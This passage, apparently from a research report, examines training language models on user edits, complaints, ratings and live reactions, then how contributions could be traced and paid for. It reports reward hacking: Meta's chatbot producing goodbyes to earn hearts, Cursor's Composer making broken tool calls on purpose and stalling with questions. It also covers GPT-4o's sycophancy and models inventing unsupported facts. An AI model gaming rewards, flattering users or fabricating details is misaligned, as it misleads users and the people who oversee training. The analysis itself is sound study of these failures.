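Even a careful edit can be bad for a model to copy if it relies on information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the notes. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. The clinician may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. A model that learns to copy such notes may learn to make up plausible laboratory results.

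Jeong and colleagues tested this on public hospital records, because the real edits were private. Three small models wrote summaries of patients' hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each one to resemble the summary a clinician had written. Training on the edited versions made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94, another's from 2.92 to 1.95, and the third's from 2.32 to 2.14.

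The researchers then had GPT-5.5 find the unsupported changes, and they undid those changes before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

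This filter suits summaries, which should contain only information from the records, but it could do harm when applied to leaflets. If the pharmacist's request didn't include the prescription or a dosing guide, nothing in the model's input would support "once", and the filter would change it back to "twice". So the company would still have to distinguish general medical knowledge from facts about one patient. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that similar judgements are hard to automate. GPT-5.5 agreed with experts only 52% of the time on whether an edit was a personal preference or a general improvement.

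Replies written by customer-support staff can also be unreliable training data. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found full support for only 74.8% of the factual claims in human operators' replies. The researchers rewrote the replies to leave out the unsupported claims before training on them. They did not separately check whether the rewritten replies were still useful, and the missing facts may have been what the customer needed.

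### Training on staff edits at Airbnb

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results from real edits at Airbnb. A model writes notes while support staff talk to customers, and the staff correct the notes. A language model then checks every correction, and human reviewers check a sample. If a correction fails, a more powerful model rewrites it. Only pairs in which the revised note is clearly better than the original go into training.

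Training on about 8,000 examples of this kind raised the model's completeness score from 0.824 to 0.842 and its overall score from 0.879 to 0.885, in a test of 1,200 conversations judged by GPT-4o. The gain was statistically significant but small. An earlier round of training on 30,000 annotated examples had raised the overall score from 0.787 to 0.879.

The annotated examples came first, when the model had more to learn, so we can't conclude that an annotated example is worth several times as much as an edit. A model also rewrote some of the edits, so the staff weren't responsible for all of the gain from them. Still, this is better evidence than the simulations that edits from ordinary work can improve a product. The staff also got some benefit, because each correction went straight into the model's instructions for the rest of that conversation.

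### Learning from the order of edits

All these methods compare a draft with a finished text. GitHub found with its edit-prediction model that a recording of how someone works can teach a model things the finished text leaves out. *NES* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns from programmers' past sequences of edits to predict where they will edit next. When the programmer needed to move elsewhere in the code, training raised a small model's accuracy from 6.6% to 72.6%. Showing the model the last three edits worked best, because a shorter history left out useful context and a longer one added noise.

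Good recordings of people editing are scarce, so researchers often have to invent the order of the edits. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) assumes that programmers work from the top of a file to the bottom, but acknowledges that they often go back. *Reviser* (2026) trains a model to write by moving a cursor, inserting and deleting, but it uses artificial training sequences instead of human keystrokes.

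*Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) teaches models to give editing instructions, such as "replace this word", instead of writing the whole text again. This would suit the pharmacist's leaflet, where 199 of the 200 words can stay. The training edits came from random damage to texts and from GPT-5 Mini, not from users. Before further training, the largest models gave usable instructions about 91% of the time but restored the exact original text only about 5% of the time.

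This work shows that a company can teach a model the mechanics of editing without recording anyone, but it would still need people in order to learn which edits are worth making and why. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) describes how research has shifted from studying what writers change to studying why they change it, helped by large public revision histories. These come from sites such as Wikipedia, where editors often leave a short comment explaining a change.

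## How models learn from replies, ratings and live use

An edit is convenient for training because the user has written out the right answer. Most users instead reply, press a button or carry on working, and the company has to infer what they were reacting to. If the pharmacist types "that's wrong, it's once a day" under her leaflet, the company has to link her complaint to the word "twice" and not to the rest of the leaflet.

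### Rescoring an answer after a complaint

Chatbots can often fix a mistake once a user has pointed it out, but they may make the same mistake in the next conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a model to answer as it would have if the user's complaint had been in its input. The method needs no ratings, annotators or rewritten answers.

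In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The software then gives the model the question again, together with the complaint and an instruction to use it as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of the old one, and the software compares this with the word's original probability:

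*Aₜ* = log( π(*wₜ* | *x*, *o*, earlier words) / π(*wₜ* | *x*, earlier words) )

Here *x* is the conversation up to and including the question, *o* is the complaint, *wₜ* is the *t*th word of the old answer, counting punctuation marks as words, and π is the model, as before.

Suppose "YES" originally had a probability of 0.5 and has 0.6 with the complaint included. Its score is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. If the probability of the comma after it drops from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's score is about −3, so training makes the comma much less likely. The next time someone asks for YES or NO, the model is more likely to stop after one word without anyone having to complain first.

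The method is a form of *self-distillation*. Distillation usually means training a model to match the output probabilities of a better model. Here the better model is the same model with the complaint in its input.

The pharmacist's complaint should suit this method well. The method would make "twice" much less likely but barely change the probability of the words after it, because it scores each word given the words before it. DPO lowers the probability of those later words too. However, the formula scores only the words in the old answer, so "once" would become more likely mainly because "twice" became less likely. A fuller version compares every word the model could have written at each point, which would raise the probability of "once" directly. Averaged over many answers, the two versions have the same effect, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler one in their experiments.

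The company also doesn't have to separate complaints from other messages first, a task GPT-4o-mini did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. In another example, a model drafts a friendly email and the user then asks for 27 times 4. That request is unrelated to the email, so the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it. When the user instead asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative scores.

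Kleine Buening and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that this training serves users. They assume that people are exponentially more likely to send messages that they value more, and that the model takes account of a message exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Then the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the replies a user might send, equals

*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

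where *r* is how much the user values answer *y*. So raising the log-ratio should tend to raise the user's satisfaction. But *Z* also depends on the answer, so the two could move apart even if the assumptions held, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions "clearly idealized".

An answer can also satisfy a user and still be wrong. If a patient wrongly insists that a medicine is taken twice a day, and the model tends to defer to users, the complaint will make the model more likely to say "twice", and training will reinforce the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the instruction that accompanies the complaint, but didn't test this.

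### Results from 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 of these ended after one answer, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 replies to learn from. The answers came from ChatGPT, so the four models in the experiment rescored ChatGPT's words instead of their own. This makes the method less exact but lets developers use old logs.

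The table gives each model's scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether the model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. The hard prompts are mostly about mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
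|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval is by far the largest. Most of the others are under three points, and some are tiny. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the last model's gain of 0.2 points is about one more prompt.

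Qwen3-4B also got worse at the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at interpreting what a user's reply implies. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the smallest model gained the most on AlpacaEval. Perhaps it learned a style that the judge scored highly without improving at mathematics. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) found that training with a related method, which doesn't use people's replies, also lowered one model's score on a question-answering test by 5.5 points.

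Selecting the conversations helped. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, compared with 51.9 for the selected ones, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The users' replies mattered too. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the ChatGPT answers in the selected conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, to 18.9.

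Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tested the same method on other tasks, with a language model playing the user. It made little difference to one model, whose average score went from 49.17 to 49.56, and seems to have harmed another, whose score fell from 49.81 to 48.69. They compared it with their own method, which splits each reply into corrections that any good answer would need, optional refinements, and material that gives no reliable guidance. The dose belongs with the corrections and the vegan pasta with the refinements. One part of the system learns the corrections as general rules, and another learns when a refinement is appropriate. Their method raised the two models' scores to 55.85 and 53.22.

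In one sample of feedback from real users, only about a fifth was general corrections, about 43% was optional refinements, and the rest gave no reliable guidance. A company that trains on everything its users say may therefore be learning mostly from feedback it shouldn't apply to everyone.

### Training on Love reactions

Han and colleagues needed a separate model to predict hearts because a heart on a message contains no words to rescore. Hearts are so rare that the researchers raised the share of hearted replies in the predictor's training examples to one in ten. The predictor took as input the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

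Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the best score. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

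| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is only about 280 more hearts per million replies, on top of roughly 1,000. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on annotators' judgements, so by the annotators' standard, the version that users gave the most hearts was the least helpful.

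The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People often add a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes produced goodbyes for no reason, and it repeatedly replied with them when one user typed gibberish several times. Both versions trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

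The training was also unlikely to make the chatbot more accurate. Han and colleagues found that their predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual company. People who use the chatbot for company may well have preferred the warmer version, so the training may have helped them more than it helped people who wanted facts.

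Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that earning hearts makes people stay.

The choice of signal can matter a lot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals from conversations with Meta's earlier chatbot BlenderBot. They trained a model to predict each signal, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of 20 possible replies from BlenderBot. Picking replies likely to get any response raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because people are more likely to answer when provoked. Picking replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words lowered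 the share from 17% to 8.5%. People who compared the replies preferred those picked for joyful responses to BlenderBot's usual ones, but did not prefer those picked for any response.

### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Programmers react to an assistant's suggestions all day without meaning to send feedback. The makers of the coding tool Cursor have trained two kinds of model on these reactions. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build.

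Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. A bad suggestion interrupts people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making the suggestion is

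0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward learns to make no suggestion when the chance of the programmer accepting one is below 25%.

The calculation works properly only with reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version's suggestions don't show how people would respond to the new ones. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking an hour and a half to two hours to release each one and collect data for the next.

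The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. They would accept about as many suggestions as before, but have over 200 fewer bad ones to dismiss. The same people who rejected the bad suggestions could benefit within hours. This is one of the better examples for the view that users already receive what they are owed.

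Composer, Cursor's other model, carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and changing code. In each round of live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The whole round takes about five hours.

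In a live test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. They don't give the starting rates or the number of users. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed in the code before, about 82 would have stayed afterwards. That is a small gain for one programmer, but it could add up for a company that repeats the process several times a day, if later rounds keep helping.

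Live training also rewarded two kinds of bad behaviour. One involved *tool calls*, the requests Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away examples with broken (incorrectly formed) tool calls, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Training taught it to do this on purpose. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

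The other problem was that Composer began asking questions to put off difficult edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. The share of replies containing edits fell. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot had the opposite problem: it asked too few questions. In both cases, the reward didn't reflect how useful a question was to the person answering it.

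Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but also harder to hide, because real users trying to get something done will object if the model cheats. They write that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for code, which often visibly fails to run, but less so when the user enjoys the bad behaviour, as happened with ChatGPT.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

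In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company said the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI thinks the update's new reward for good user ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

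Adding a reward based on users' ratings can change which answer training favours. Suppose a patient who feels better says he wants to stop taking his medicine. The main reward gives 1.0 to an answer that warns him against stopping and 0.8 to one that praises him for listening to his body, so on its own it favours the warning. Users' ratings give the warning 0.3 and the praise 0.7. If the company gives the main reward a weight of 0.6 and the ratings 0.4, the warning scores 0.72 and the praise 0.76. Training now favours the praise, although the main reward still scores the warning higher and nobody has decided that the warning matters less.

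The ratings may not have caused most of the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it on its own. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In its live tests, OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, usage, and users' preferences between answers. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company released the update because of the positive signs from users, and later called this "the wrong call". If a company uses ratings both to train a model and to check it, the check can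 easily miss whatever the ratings got wrong.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when live tests look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal, but Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether people keep using a chatbot are much harder to predict from a single reply.

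About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The ratings probably helped to make the model worse, including for people who had never rated a reply, which makes it harder to say that better models automatically repay users for their feedback.

### What the gains would have been without the feedback

All these gains depend on what the researchers compared the trained model with. Meta's comparison was the cleanest, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, but Meta mainly measured what it was training for. Cursor compared Tab with the model it replaced, which may have differed in other ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model with itself before training. None of these comparisons shows whether the same effort spent on other data would have worked as well.

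Jin and colleagues came closer to answering that. In one version of their training, the model rewrote its answers using the users' replies. In another, it wrote new answers to the same requests without seeing the replies.

| Test | Before training | Trained without users' replies | Trained with users' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
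| Imitation of individual users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

On the two standard tests, the model made about 96% of its gain without the replies. In the last test, an automatic judge used a user's past conversations to decide which answers that user would prefer. The replies mattered more in that test, but the model still made about 70% of its gain without them.

A different method scored far higher on AlpacaEval. The model wrote 64 answers to each request and was trained to favour the best over the worst, as picked by an existing scoring model. This method scored 77.0 without any information about the users. Giving the scoring model a summary of each user's preferences raised the score only to 77.9, though it helped more when the test measured how well answers suited individual users.

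These results suggest that a company can replace most users' complaints if it only wants a generally better chatbot. They are weaker evidence about specialist corrections, because the scoring model can't reward the correct drug dose, for example, if it can't identify it. All the versions also trained on real people's requests, which may have improved the model more than the complaints did, though people who want payment or credit for corrections seldom mention these requests.

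When Jin and colleagues left out their quality checks, the gain on the test that imitates users fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Most of the gain therefore depended on filtering the replies, which is work the company does.

### Paid and simulated users

Some of the comparisons also bear on whether a company could pay people for feedback instead. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. They kept one answer from each pair and labelled it as better or worse, so that the data resembled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A scoring model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This suggests that the yes-or-no format isn't the main weakness of user ratings. The bigger problem is probably that users press the button for reasons unrelated to the answer's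 quality, such as saying goodbye. Paid annotators can be told to ignore such reasons.

But annotators would struggle to replace users' reactions at Tab's scale. If Cursor paid people one cent to judge each of Tab's 400 million daily requests, it would spend $4 million a day. It could get by with a sample, but annotators unfamiliar with the code would still have to guess what the programmer was about to do next, which the programmer already knows and indicates by pressing a key.

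Simulated users are cheaper than real ones. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the mistakes, and turned the marks into complaints from simulated users, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on these complaints raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test whether their method could adapt to one person's style. After 50 interactions, an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers more than 85% of the time. However, the same kind of model played both the user and the judge, and real people are much less consistent, as Gröner and Chiou found when they studied edits.

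Simulated users also give clearer feedback than real users. Li and colleagues classified feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a real problem, was specific and told the model what to do. By that standard, simulated users gave usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, and real users on 50.4%. A company that wants clean training data might therefore prefer simulated users, but they can only point out problems that the model behind them can recognise. For example, if the model can't identify the correct dose of a drug, the pharmacist it simulates won't flag a wrong one.

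Cursor uses both simulated tasks and users' live reactions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company trained further on a large collection of code, then mainly on coding tasks in simulated sessions. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, it credited the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. Cursor seems to have used live reactions later, to adjust a model that had learned most of its skill from other training. Jackson and colleagues say they still want these reactions because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

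A small staff of annotators may also be too similar to one another. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on about the same amount of data from 10 users. The first did better in tests of how well the models suited individual users. So a company that could easily do without any one person's replies may still need replies from many different people. This fits Benn and Lazar's view that users have a stronger complaint as a group than individually.

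## Whether a gain can be traced to a person and priced

To pay the pharmacist for the effect of her edit, a company would have to know that she changed "twice" to "once" and work out how much that improved the model. Any company could keep a record of who changed what. Measuring the effect on the model is much harder, especially when other pharmacists have made the same change.

### Keeping a record

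*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of training data came from, who made it and on what terms. For the pharmacist's edit, the record would need to include the draft, her version, the date, a code standing for her account, her profession if the company has checked it, and the permission she had given at the time. It should also state whether the edit belongs to her or to the pharmacy. Later entries would show whether a filter kept the edit, whether a model rewrote it and which versions of the assistant trained on it. Pistilli and Trevelin mention a documentation project called ABOUT ML that asks developers to track provenance and limits on use in detail.

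Even with a careful record, contributions become hard to trace at some stages. If ten pharmacists make the same correction and the company merges the corrections into one training example, the record has to keep all ten codes or it will leave out nine people. If a pharmacist only complains and a model writes the better answer, the record can show that both were involved but not how to divide the credit.

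Ratings are the hardest to trace. Meta's chatbot trained on a scoring model's predictions of hearts, so no log entry could connect one person's heart to one change in the chatbot. Min, Lee and colleagues traced individual judgements as far as the scoring model (*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, 2025). They used the results to flag 100 suspicious judgements in a public dataset, and human annotators decided that 47 were mislabelled. This is a good way to find bad feedback, but it doesn't measure any judgement's effect on a chatbot.

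### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose the records are perfect. Pharmacists A and B have both corrected the dose of the same common medicine, and pharmacist C has corrected the dose of a rarer one. The company trains a version of its model on every combination of their corrections and tests each version:

| Corrections used in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A's alone, or B's alone | 70 |
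| C's alone | 62 |
| A's and B's | 71 |
| A's and C's, or B's and C's | 72 |
| All three | 73 |

The simplest measure of a contribution is *leave-one-out*, which is how far the score falls when the company retrains the model without it. Without A's corrections, the score falls from 73 to 72, so A is worth 1 point. B is also worth 1, and C is worth 2. These values add up to 4, although the three pharmacists together raised the score by 13. C also seems twice as valuable as A, even though A's corrections alone raised the score by 10 and C's alone by 2. A and B each look dispensable only because the other's corrections are still in the training data. Without both of them, the score would fall to 62.

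The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this. It treats the three pharmacists as arriving one at a time and gives each credit for the rise in the score when she arrives. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all six possible orders. A adds 10 points in the three orders where she arrives before B and 1 point in the three where she arrives after B, so her average is 5.5, as is B's. C adds 2 points in every order. The values add up to 13, the whole gain.

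*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive for dividing money. The values add up to the total, people who contribute equally receive equal amounts, people who add nothing receive no money, and a person's values for separate tasks can be added together.

The choice of method matters a great deal for people who make the same correction. If a hundred pharmacists correct the same dose, leave-one-out will probably give them no credit, while Shapley values will give each of them about a hundredth of the credit. In the smaller example, A would have been credited with 10 points without B. Adding B raised the score by 1 point and reduced A's credit by 4.5 points.

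The company could instead pay each person for the gain their correction added to those sent before it. If A was first, B second and C third, they would get 10, 1 and 2 points, which also adds up to 13. This rewards A for speed and penalizes B, who may have sent the same correction an hour later.

The problem largely disappears if the company values A and B as a group. Removing both reduces the gain by 11 points and removing C reduces it by 2, so leave-one-out now accounts for the whole gain, and the Shapley values are also 11 and 2. This is a practical reason to pay people as a group when their corrections overlap. The members would still have to divide the money, but they could choose their own rule for doing so.

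All these values depend on the test. If the company counted the questions about C's medicine five times as heavily, C would be worth 10 points and would overtake A, even though no one's corrections had changed. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that small, reasonable changes to the scoring rule can shift this kind of value substantially. A company that both pays the correctors and chooses the test therefore has a lot of control over who gets paid.

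### The cost of measuring

To calculate exact Shapley values for *n* contributors, the company has to train 2ⁿ − 1 models besides the original. That is seven models for three people and more than a billion for 30. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* estimates the values from 64 random orders instead of every possible order, but each order still needs many test results.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut for valuing data in preference learning. In theory, training on one dataset and then another changes the relative probabilities of two answers by amounts that add up. So they could train one model on each of nine datasets and calculate how the combinations would score a fixed set of answers, which reduced 511 training runs to nine. The errors were at most twice the variation from repeating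 the same training with different random settings. The datasets' values were also broadly consistent across three scoring models, though two datasets stood out under one of them. That is somewhat reassuring after Diehl and Wilson's warning. But the method still needs one training run per dataset, which would be impractical for valuing the data of a million individual users.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, valued records without any training. They showed a model one record as an example and measured how much more likely this made it to give the recorded answer to a similar request. Valuing 160,800 preference pairs took 9.69 hours on a high-end chip, compared with at least 2,600 hours for a method based on retraining. If an hour costs $2, their method costs less than $20 and the retraining method more than $5,000.

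The values that took less computation agreed moderately well with those from a fuller version of the same calculation. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. However, both versions measure how useful a record is as an example in the model's input, which may differ from its effect in training. Song and colleagues mainly used the values to find bad records. In one test, another model confirmed contradictions in 18 of 70 pairs of records their method picked out, compared with 4 of 70 in a random sample. Their method seems much better suited to cleaning a dataset than to deciding anyone's pay.

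### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of leaving out one training example, without retraining. For a correction *c* and a question *q* with a known answer, the estimate is

influence(*c*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*c*)

Here *g*(*c*), the *gradient*, is a list that gives, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the model's error on the correction changes as that weight increases slightly. *g*(*q*) is the same list for the question. *H* describes how the model's overall training error curves as the weights change, and its inverse adjusts for that curvature.

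The idea is easier to see without *H*. Suppose a model has only two weights, with *g*(*c*) = (2, 1) and *g*(*q*) = (3, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6, which is positive, so training on the correction also helps the model with the question. If *g*(*c*) were (−1, 4), the result would be negative, −3, and training on the correction would make the model worse at it.

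A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate *H* because they can't calculate it exactly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of language models. The leave-one-out result that the formula estimates can itself vary, because retraining a model on the same data can produce a somewhat different model.

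### Tests on language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in a setting where they could check the answer. They trained small language models with and without the sentences relevant to particular facts, and picked out facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. Then they used three versions of the method to find the ten training sentences that had most influenced each fact.

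Relevant sentences got higher scores on average, but in the best result for facts, only 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In another test, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half. Sentences like these may help a model learn, so they aren't all mistakes. Still, a payment scheme based on these scores might pay someone who mentioned Paris in passing and miss the person who wrote that it was the capital of France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation.

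*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well attribution methods work when many documents teach the same fact. The researchers trained a larger model, with about four billion weights, on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive words. Both TRAK and EK-FAC therefore did worst when many documents taught the same fact, which is the situation A and B are in.

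Part of the trouble is that the methods average over every word in a document, and only a few words contain the fact. In a 200-word leaflet, "once" would be the only word the pharmacist changed. The methods also measure error in a way that makes a correction seem less important the better the model has learned it. If the model gives the right word a probability of *p*, the usual gradient for that word includes the factor 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.8 when the model gives "once" a probability of 0.2, but only 0.01 after training has raised the probability to 0.99.

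Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. These two simple changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of the right documents that the methods found, so tracing may not always work as badly as it has so far. But finding the right documents is easier than working out how much each one is worth.

Companies could also reduce what they owe by continuing to train. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) imagines a neutral third party that divides money according to which training passages most influenced a model's output. The researchers trained a small model on 20 books, treating 15 as books whose authors were owed money and five as free to use. At first the authors received 72 cents of each dollar. Further training on their books should have made the model rely on them more, but it reduced the authors' share to 65 cents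 when influence was estimated with TRAK and 67 cents with LoGra.

Training the model to do worse on the free books at the same time reduced the authors' share to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra. An automatic judge identified the book the model was imitating more often than before. But the model's accuracy at predicting the authors' text fell from 68% to 48%, and few companies would damage a product that badly to save on royalties. The smaller cut is more worrying, even though accuracy fell somewhat there too, because companies often do further training and could reduce people's pay without meaning to.

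*ANML* (2026) suggests paying contributors according to the weight their data receives during training. In its experiments, signals about the quality of a contributor's data as a whole worked three to four times better than signals about single examples, because mistakes tend to come from a person's methods or knowledge rather than at random. It may therefore be more reliable to judge a pharmacist by a year of corrections than by a single correction. But the company would have to keep the corrections linked to her for that year, which is bad for her privacy.

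Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that tracing outputs to training data is "still largely unsolved", and that outsiders can't do it unless companies disclose what they trained on.

### Taking a correction out again

A pharmacist who withdraws permission to use her correction may want more than a promise that the company won't use it again. Deleting it from the log doesn't change the models already trained on it. The most thorough remedy is to retrain them without it. Pistilli and Trevelin say the cost, time and technical difficulty make immediate and complete removal nearly impossible.

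*Machine unlearning* is a quicker alternative that adjusts a finished model so that it does worse on chosen text. Keating and colleagues used it on the five free books for a different purpose, but their results give some idea of the side effects. After further training on the authors' books alone, the model's accuracy on those books was 60.5%. Adding gentle unlearning of the free books reduced this to 58.0%, and stronger unlearning reduced it to 48.4%. Unlearning some books therefore lowered the model's accuracy on others. One corrected word is much less to unlearn than five books, but a large company might get thousands of removal requests.

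Retraining doesn't always remove the knowledge either. The model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. After they retrained it without the sentences that seemed to support those facts, it still got about 400 right. Their filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can pick up a fact from related ones. If A withdraws her correction, the model will probably still get the dose right because of B. That is good for patients, and A can hardly object. A right to removal can stop a company from using her correction, but it can't guarantee that the knowledge will be gone from the model.

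Removal is easier if the company plans for it. It could keep corrections as written notes outside the model's weights, as CIPHER does with users' preferences, and delete a note on request. Wührl and colleagues also mention models built from separate parts that train on different data. A company could train one part on pharmacists' corrections and switch it off if the pharmacists withdrew, though this method works better for a whole profession than for one person.

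### Ways to divide the money

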